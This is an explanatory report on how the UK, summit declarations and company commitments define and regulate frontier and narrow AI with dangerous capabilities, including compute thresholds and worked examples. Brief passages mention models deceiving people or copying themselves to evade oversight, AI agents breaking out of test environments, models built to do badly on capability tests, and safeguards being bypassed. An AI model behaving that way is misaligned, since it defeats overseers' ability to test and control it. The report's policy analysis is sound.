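# How governments regulate frontier AI and narrow AI with dangerous capabilities

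## General-purpose models, narrow models and the ways a law can tell them apart

Since 2023, governments have been writing rules for AI models that could help someone do harm on a very large scale, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Most of these rules target general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, write essays, fix software and answer questions about chemistry. Statutes often call such models foundation models. Narrow models do one job, but they can also be dangerous. A program that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin. The UK, the US, the EU, South Korea, China, Japan and India classify AI models differently, and a developer's duties depend heavily on its model's category.

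### Breadth and strength

The glossary in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to that year's international meeting at Bletchley Park, describes narrow AI as "designed to perform a single task or narrow set of tasks", and adds that what the system learns from its task will not automatically carry over to others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. Both definitions concern how many things a system can do, not how well it does them.

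Narrow systems have been beating people at specific tasks for decades. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, and according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) it does so more accurately than the most capable scientists. The "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Its "Superhuman Narrow AI" category includes AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish.

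Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or beyond the level of today's most advanced, roughly as the 2023 summit used the term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be general without being near the frontier, since generality describes the range of tasks it can do, not how it compares with its contemporaries.

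Breadth is hard to measure because the number of tasks a model can do depends on how finely one divides them. Predicting the structure of proteins can count as one task, or as several if one separately counts predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing ring-shaped peptides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts them separately, and so lists AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold that also handles molecules other than proteins, as general-purpose AI, along with Evo 2, a model of DNA. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already counted a model as general-purpose if it could do a wide variety of tasks within one field, such as structural biology. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (October 2023) instead classed AlphaFold as "powerful narrow AI".

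It put the image generator DALL·E 3 there too, but the 2026 report lists it in its table of general-purpose AI. The same UK department published both documents, though outside experts wrote the later one. If a statute refers only to "a wide range of tasks", people can disagree in the same way about which models it covers, and legal duties depend on the answer.

A developer can fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on data for a particular job. The product may have one advertised use while the underlying model keeps much of its general ability. The interim report treats a system built on such a model as general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts a model as general-purpose if people can adapt it to many tasks, whatever it does at the moment. The UK glossary classifies AI by what its maker designed it to do, so a developer could argue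 that a fine-tuned model is narrow. A law that covers models "designed to" do many tasks may therefore cover different models from a law that covers models that "can" do them.

### Dangerous capabilities and open weights

A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help cause severe harm. "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 paper by researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, defined frontier AI as foundation models that could have such capabilities. Its examples, cited in the law firm Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), include letting non-experts design new biochemical weapons, running mass disinformation campaigns with little effort, and carrying out cyberattacks that do unprecedented harm. Bristows noted that the paper's definition of frontier AI leaves out a narrow model built specifically to make a compound as toxic as possible.

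People disagree about how much this omission matters. To decide which legal provisions were about general-purpose AI, Schwab and colleagues assumed that narrow systems never create a risk of losing human control or give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They did not test this assumption, which is reasonable for loss of control but doubtful for weapons, where the toxicity model is an obvious counterexample. The UK government accepted in 2023 that some narrow AI can have potentially dangerous capabilities, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, although it is about general-purpose AI, calls narrow AI potentially "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

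How a developer releases a model also affects the danger. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. With closed weights, users reach the model through the developer's website or programming interface, and the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and shut off accounts. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. (Open source is a stricter term that usually also requires publishing things like the code and training data.) *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that open models help science, competition and privacy and let outsiders inspect them more deeply, but that malicious actors may find them easier to misuse. A duty to monitor users makes little sense for a nonprofit that has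 put its weights online, because people can run the model privately.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

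For most language models, and for biological models with a similar design, there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the pieces into which developers cut the training data, such as parts of words or single letters of DNA. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only the ones in use. It is still accurate enough for legal thresholds, which tend to be a factor of ten apart.

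Take a model with 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 2.16 × 10^24, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations

About 11,400 A100s running at full speed could do that much computation in a week, though real training runs are slower. A threshold of 10^26 operations is about 46 times higher. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using what they call an optimistic assumption about chip rental and excluding staff and earlier experiments. At the same rate, the example model would cost about $1.5 million, which a well-funded charity could afford.

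Researchers disagree about what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest stage. They say fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and each would have to recalculate the total. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would. Their case has weakened since 2024 because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, gains have increasingly come from later training and from extra computing at the time of use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead recommends counting all of a project's compute, except for pre-existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.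 Counting only the end-to-end training run, without discarded branches, would let developers leave out large parts of their work.

Distillation makes a model's training compute even harder to add up. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student gains abilities that one would not expect from its own compute total.

### Triggers and duties

A trigger is the fact that brings a model or its developer under a rule. Lawmakers have six main ones to choose from:

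- Generality: the model can do many different tasks.
- Training compute: training took more than a set number of operations.
- Training data: the model learned mainly from a sensitive kind of data, such as DNA or protein sequences.
- Measured capability: the model passed a set level in a test of some dangerous skill.
- Company size: the developer's revenue or spending is above a set sum.
- Purpose: someone built the model, or uses it, for a particular end.

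Some of these are thresholds, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the term. The law sets a fixed value for some quantity and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Assessing generality or purpose takes judgment instead. Schwab and colleagues also found laws under which a public authority formally designates the systems covered, and laws that apply according to the kind of content a system produces.

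The duties that follow run from light to heavy:

- Publish: the developer makes its safety plans or test results public.
- Report: the developer notifies a regulator of a new model or a serious incident.
- Test: the developer checks the model for dangerous capabilities.
- Audit: an outside body checks whether the developer meets the rules.
- Block: a regulator delays, restricts or stops the model's release.
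- Ban: nobody may make, supply or possess the system, or use it in a given way.

Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that the more crudely a trigger tracks risk, the lighter and less final the attached duty should be. They rate training compute as only a medium guide to risk, but it is easy to measure, hard to cheat on and known before training starts, so they would use it as a first filter that leads to notification and testing. The test results would then decide which safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler rate capability tests as a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and they are easier to game because a developer can choose convenient tests or build a model that does badly on them. These ratings are the two researchers' own first pass and concern general-purpose models. For specialised biological tools, they were unsure that compute thresholds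 make sense at all, because data quality matters more and the tools need about 100 times less compute, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a great many developers.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. This avoids arguments over how to count operations and puts the duties on firms that can afford them. It does not address dangerous tools from small laboratories, though Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about frontier AI, not such tools.

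Lawmakers who write a ban must also choose what it targets. Schwab and colleagues distinguish bans on what a system can do, on what people do with it and on harmful results. The first kind requires someone to examine systems in advance, the second requires policing conduct, and the third depends on incident reports and liability after the harm has happened.

### Five example systems

Five hypothetical systems show how much the choice of trigger matters.

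- System A is a general-purpose model from a company worth many billions of dollars. Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- System B is a biological sequence model, trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences. A nonprofit trained it with about 2 × 10^24 operations, as in the worked example, and released it with open weights.
- System C is a small protein-design tool from a university laboratory, whose makers want new enzymes and medicines.
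- System D is a mid-sized general-purpose model that its developer trained further to find flaws in software. Defenders need that skill to repair the flaws, and attackers can use it to break in.
- System E is a small image model that someone built to produce child sexual abuse images.

A compute threshold of 10^26 covers A and misses the other four. Lowering it to 10^24 adds B, along with many ordinary general-purpose models that nobody is worried about, but still misses C and E. D's compute total barely increases when the developer adds the training that makes it dangerous, so a test of its hacking ability is the best trigger for D. B can count as general or narrow depending on how finely one divides biology into tasks. A rule based on training data would cover B either way, and might also cover C. A rule based on company size would miss both, because neither a nonprofit nor a university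 laboratory has the revenue of a large AI firm. A rule based on purpose would identify E without a compute count or an expert evaluation, but it would miss C, because the people who built C meant no harm.

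## Whether "frontier AI" included narrow systems at the AI summits

Governments first tried to agree on which AI models worried them at four international summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The texts signed there are unenforceable and set up no regulator or penalties. Their definitions still matter because AI companies wrote safety policies to fit them, and some lawmakers have since made such policies compulsory. The 2023 definitions could include narrow AI, but the one companies agreed to in 2024 excluded it.

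### The UK's two papers before Bletchley

In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government used "frontier AI" only for general-purpose models, but the summit's scope also included, in some cases, "specific narrow AI" with potentially dangerous capabilities. The government explained that nobody could be certain how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how much risk would come from general AI using narrow AI as a tool. For example, a chatbot might run a protein-design program for a user who doesn't know how to run it.

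The government limited the summit to two categories of risk: misuse (such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems) and loss of control over advanced AI. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's policies. The summit therefore did not cover narrow systems that sort job applications, even if their decisions were unfair.

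The paper uses the word "narrow" inconsistently. The glossary defines it by a system's design, but elsewhere the government applied the term to particular uses of the technology. In the second sense, a general-purpose model used to answer a bank's customers could count as narrow AI.

Weeks later, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper, as background for the summit. It leaves out AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo because such systems cannot do as wide a variety of tasks as frontier AI. Officials attributed the omission to the paper's limited focus and did not claim that such systems were safe. They also stated that the paper was not government policy, so it did not formally change the summit's scope. They mentioned narrow AI again only when they listed teams of narrow and general models among the cheap ways to make frontier AI more capable, which is close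 to the concern about tool use in the scope paper.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They included the US, China, India, Japan and South Korea, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It therefore counts some narrow AI as part of the frontier, which the scope paper had listed separately.

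It is unclear how much narrow AI this definition covers. The condition after the second dash, "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", could apply only to general-purpose models or to narrow systems as well. On the first reading, any relevant narrow system with a harmful capability is frontier AI, however simple it is. On the second, a narrow system must also match the best models, presumably at its own task. The newest protein-design tool might then qualify, while an older one that could still help someone design a toxin would not. The dashes favour the first reading, since they set the narrow systems apart from the rest of the sentence. But the signatories did not explain "relevant" or appoint anyone to decide which systems it describes.

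The declaration's promises are general. The signatories said that those who develop frontier capabilities have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies and support an international research network. They also accepted that countries might classify risks differently according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so the declaration did not require a common set of categories.

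Taken literally, it gives a university laboratory with a dangerous protein-design tool the same strong responsibility as OpenAI. There is little sign that people at the summit took it that way. The chairs' summaries of the first day's eight roundtables, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), never mention narrow AI. Participants in the roundtable on misuse discussed GPT-4 and its equivalents, which they thought made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, described the summit's scope as the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. But he noted that a US executive order issued days before the summit had set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

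The UK government's practical advice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, was written for a still smaller audience, "a very small number of AI organisations". It offered a menu of practices, including responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance what safeguards it will add as its models grow more capable. According to the paper, this practice was not designed for "lower capability or non-frontier AI systems". Responsible capability scaling became the core of what companies promised in Seoul.

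### Seoul: governments and companies

The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. India signed only the ministers' statement. China signed neither, but later signed in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of UK AI regulation. Both Seoul texts refer to frontier AI without defining it, and neither mentions narrow AI. The leaders said they were building on Bletchley, so one could argue that the Bletchley definition carries over, but the texts leave this unclear.

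The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley signatories. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They saw similar risks in a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The weapons test would suit a protein-design tool as well as a chatbot, because it depends on what the model helps people do, but the ministers applied it to frontier AI models and systems. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains such thresholds.

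Companies made their own promises in Seoul. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with the names of the first 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, which made 20. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. It also promised to:

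- assess the risks of its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with reasons and specific examples
- explain what safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds
- in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could do so.

The companies agreed to report publicly on how they carried this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to share any details they withheld with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

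The last paragraph of the commitments limits every reference to AI models or systems in the text to frontier AI. The companies adopted the UK's 2023 definition of frontier AI, which covers only general-purpose models, and left out the Bletchley phrase about narrow AI.

A company that makes only protein-design tools could therefore sign the commitments without taking on any obligations. The definition also leaves out specialised products from the companies that did sign. Google, for example, does not have to set a danger threshold for AlphaFold under the commitments. Some experts classify AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, but to be covered it would also have to match the most advanced models across a wide variety of tasks. The commitments require a company to assess whether its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether its specialised programs could.

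Companies can go further if they choose. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42 mentions biological design tools. G42 wrote that there was less research on how to test these tools and reduce their risks, but that it was still "critical" to develop measures for them "over time". The framework leaves this work for later and sets no threshold for the tools.

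### The protein designers' own commitments

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, researchers who use AI to design proteins published the nearest counterpart for narrow biological tools, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. They also agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and to support better screening methods.

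These promises suit a field of small laboratories. Making a designed protein usually means ordering DNA that encodes it, so screening the order can stop a dangerous design from being made, whichever program produced it. But the promise about suppliers covers only the signatories' own purchases. If a signatory publishes a tool with open weights, anyone can download it and order DNA from a company that doesn't screen orders. The scientists also didn't set a level of danger at which they would withhold a tool, unlike the Seoul companies, which had promised to set one for their models. They signed as individuals, and nobody can penalise a signatory who breaks the promises or compel a laboratory to sign.

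### How far companies kept the Seoul promises

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 companies as having published a framework by March 2025, soon after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR listed the other six as having published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

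The total was still 12 when METR updated its comparison in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the 20 had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

Not all the published frameworks contain what the companies had agreed to include. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous skill that call for stronger safeguards. Those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not, though this is not necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul wording was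 "not to develop or deploy", so a company with only one of the two would need to explain the omission.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues allowed that this may be natural, since other industries have had decades of practice at managing risk. They were more concerned that the promises are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept them.

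An earlier promise gives some reason for doubt. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The Seoul commitments remain voluntary, but California law now requires part of what companies promised in Seoul. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

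### Paris and New Delhi

The later summits moved away from the question of which models are dangerous. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris statement, and that the US and UK refused. The signatories called for a diverse, human-centred AI industry and help for developing countries. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the text, including a note at the top that limits the statement to civil uses of AI. The statement does not distinguish frontier or narrow AI from other AI.

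The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) drew far more support. The copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, including the US, the UK and China, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Broad agreement was easier because the declaration requires so little. Its signatories took note of several voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and recognised the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures". They mentioned neither frontier nor narrow AI. In the passage most relevant to biological tools, on science, they supported wider access to AI research infrastructure and did not mention misuse.

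Companies at the New Delhi summit signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, but neither of the two commitments depends on whether a model could cause severe harm. According to Nolan's Fortune article *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the companies would publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI, to help policymakers understand its effects on jobs and the economy. They would also strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. *The Big Picture*, an account by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

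Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of this reached the official outcome. A stronger text would have needed agreement from the US, whose representative Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", TIME reported.

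Companies have kept making voluntary promises outside the summits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, several of the same companies and Microsoft agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for "responsible development", LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The firms named in both reports are large technology companies and developers of general-purpose models.

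### The definitions applied to the five systems

The Paris and New Delhi texts do not define a class of dangerous models, and the Seoul governments did not define "frontier AI". Under the other four texts, the five example systems would be classified roughly as follows.

| System | UK scope paper | UK discussion paper | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: very large general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its developer signed |
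| B: open biological sequence model | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| C: university protein-design tool | If it has dangerous capabilities | No | If it has harmful capabilities | No |
| D: mid-sized model with hacking skills | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| E: abuse-image model | No | No | Only on a literal reading | No |

Whether B and C qualify depends on what the tools can do, which someone would have to test. Both texts that include narrow AI refer to capabilities, so the makers' good intentions do not matter. C might fall outside the Bletchley Declaration if narrow systems have to match the most advanced ones, because it is a small tool and a larger laboratory may have built a better one.

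E is narrow and plainly harmful, so it fits the literal wording of the Bletchley definition. However, the signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of risks such as disinformation, and they would probably not have considered an image generator "relevant". The UK's scope paper excludes E more clearly, because the harm E does is outside the paper's two categories of risk.

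D is harder to classify. It is a general-purpose model, but it is too weak overall to match the most advanced models, so it is not frontier AI in the ordinary sense. It counts as narrow only if the classification depends on the job its developer trained it for, not on what else it can do. Otherwise it belongs to neither class, even though cyberattacks were among the dangers that the Bletchley signatories cared about most.

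## The UK's category of highly capable narrow AI

Three months after the Bletchley summit, the UK government made highly capable narrow AI a separate category in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). In this document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) responded to written comments on its March 2023 white paper, which set out planned AI policy. DSIT created its categories to help it regulate the most powerful AI, but argued for binding duties in only one of them. Parliament has never put the category of highly capable narrow AI into a statute.

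### Three kinds of powerful AI

DSIT's definitions were roughly these:

- Highly capable general-purpose AI: foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and are at least as capable as today's most advanced models.
- Highly capable narrow AI: foundation models that can do a narrow set of tasks, "normally within a specific field such as biology", and are at least as capable as today's most advanced models.
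- Agentic AI: an emerging group of technologies that can competently complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet, coding software and narrow AI models.

The narrow category therefore contains only foundation models, which excludes even the strongest chess engines. The wording is slightly odd, because DSIT's glossary defines foundation models as ones that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and it is hard to see how such a model could do only a narrow set. DSIT presumably meant systems like the DNA model Evo 2, which can do many tasks within biology but few outside it. It also noted that highly capable systems might be built on other technology, so DSIT may have intended the restriction to foundation models to be temporary.

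DSIT's definition also requires a narrow model to match the best existing models, whereas the Bletchley Declaration left unclear whether narrow models had to. DSIT probably meant the best models at the same tasks, since it expected highly capable narrow models to be superhuman at them. The definition doesn't require a model to be dangerous, so a weather model could qualify if it forecast more accurately than any other. A model for designing nerve agents would not qualify if its performance were mediocre.

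The agentic category overlaps with the first one. An agent that runs on a leading chatbot's model belongs to both.

### Binding duties for general-purpose developers only

For most AI, DSIT wanted to regulate how the technology was used rather than the technology itself. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. For example, the medicines regulator would continue to deal with medical software, and the data protection regulator with systems that process personal information. Regulators had no new legal duty to follow the principles.

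DSIT thought general-purpose models fitted this arrangement badly. One flawed model could do harm in both hospitals and recruitment, and no single regulator covers both. Existing rules also tend to apply to the business that uses an AI system, which may be unable to find or fix a fault in a model another company built. DSIT gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool and faces a discrimination claim, although the bias came from a foreign company's foundation model.

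It therefore made a case for future binding duties on "the small number of developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems". It suggested identifying them by combining training compute with tests of capability in risky areas, and adjusting the thresholds as AI advanced, but gave no figures. The duties could include disclosing information about training data, managing risks, meeting corporate governance standards and acting against misuse or bias. DSIT proposed no separate duties for agents. It expected the duties on general-purpose developers, along with government testing, to deal with the risk of AI acting outside human control.

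DSIT devoted one paragraph to narrow models. It said they might need "a different set of interventions" if they had potentially dangerous capabilities, but it did not describe any. It thought an existing regulator was more likely to be able to deal with a narrow system than with a general one, and said it would keep gathering evidence. Elsewhere it accepted that it might one day have to give developers of highly capable narrow systems new responsibilities too.

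The assumption about existing regulators is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays but weak for protein design. A design tool that a laboratory gives away is not a medical device and need not process anyone's personal data. The Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, but publishing software is not laboratory work. DSIT warned that someone could use a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds, but did not name a regulator that would prevent it. For biological risks, it pointed to the government's Biological Security Strategy and to the screening of synthetic DNA, which can catch a dangerous order but places no duty on the model's maker. DSIT's complaint that the law overlooks developers applies to these tools as well.

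### The promised bill

Under the conditions DSIT set, ministers would legislate only if they doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively and found that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also need to be confident that a law would significantly reduce those risks without unduly harming innovation and competition.

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. Like DSIT's proposal, the promise did not cover small specialised tools. Heaton (2026) pointed out in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that the government had still not introduced a bill more than two years after the election. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), a roundup for public relations professionals, reported that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary,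 had "all but" confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no bill.

The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, announced 37 bills in May 2026. None of them was for regulating frontier AI. One, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

Pressure for a law grew over the summer, after AI agents broke out of test environments. In September the government refused to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligent AI, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. A government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*,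 Business Quarter, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Ministers turned to a bill already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October, the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill's regime could also deal with cyberattacks by AI and with AI that escapes human control, for instance through reports of near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The purpose of the resulting amendment, dated 19 October, was to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The government would consult industry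 and fill in the details through secondary legislation.

The amendment may be broader than that. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would be an awkward way to regulate biological tools, because ministers presented it as a response to cyber and loss-of-control risks.

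On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His position leaves little of the 2024 promise, but it is compatible with the amendment, since a power to inspect some companies does not oblige every developer to submit its models for testing.

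### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, research ways to make them safer and share what it learned. DSIT wrote that the Institute "is not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe. If the Institute found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than bias or free speech.

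Companies give the Institute access to their models voluntarily. Parliament has not given it a general power to demand a model, and the Institute cannot fine a company or stop a release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused access. In October 2026 Narayan announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that officials had spent weeks negotiating with the companies and the US government "to retain access", which suggests they thought they might lose it.

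The Institute works on chemistry and biology, but mostly by testing general-purpose models. It published its first overview of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the report drew on tests of more than 30 models, "primarily general-purpose Large Language Models". The government's factsheet (AI Security Institute, 2025) calls the relevant area of testing "biology and chemistry assistance". According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the models had far surpassed experts with PhDs in some aspects of both subjects, and people could get past the safeguards of every model the Institute tested.

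These findings about chatbots are worrying, but they are little help in judging how dangerous a protein-design tool is. Such a tool might produce a harmful design even if it could not answer a single question about laboratory methods, so testing it would mean assessing its designs.

DSIT's description of the Institute does not prevent it from studying narrow AI. DSIT asked it to study "the most advanced current AI capabilities", including open-source systems. The Institute can download open-weight models and study them without the developer's cooperation. Its focus on general-purpose models is a matter of priorities. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister's written answer to an MP, describes the Institute's purpose as understanding "frontier AI risks".

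### Reasons to wait and reasons to act

In 2024 the UK government wanted to wait before legislating because it did not yet understand the risks well enough. DSIT argued that rules introduced too soon could miss the real dangers, go out of date or stifle innovation. But it expected that every country would eventually need legislation.

By December 2026, the main argument against a law was that Britain lacked leverage. Reynolds told the BBC that the country might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one, and that the AI race was largely between the US and China. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared the Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that passing a law was "not as easy" a remedy as people suggested.

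This argument has some force. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the leading models come from US and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. If those companies stopped cooperating, the government would know less about the models, but people in Britain could still be harmed by attacks that used them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company that withdrew its products would lose British customers, whereas ending the Institute's early access would not reduce its sales, so a threat to withdraw is less credible than a threat to end early access.

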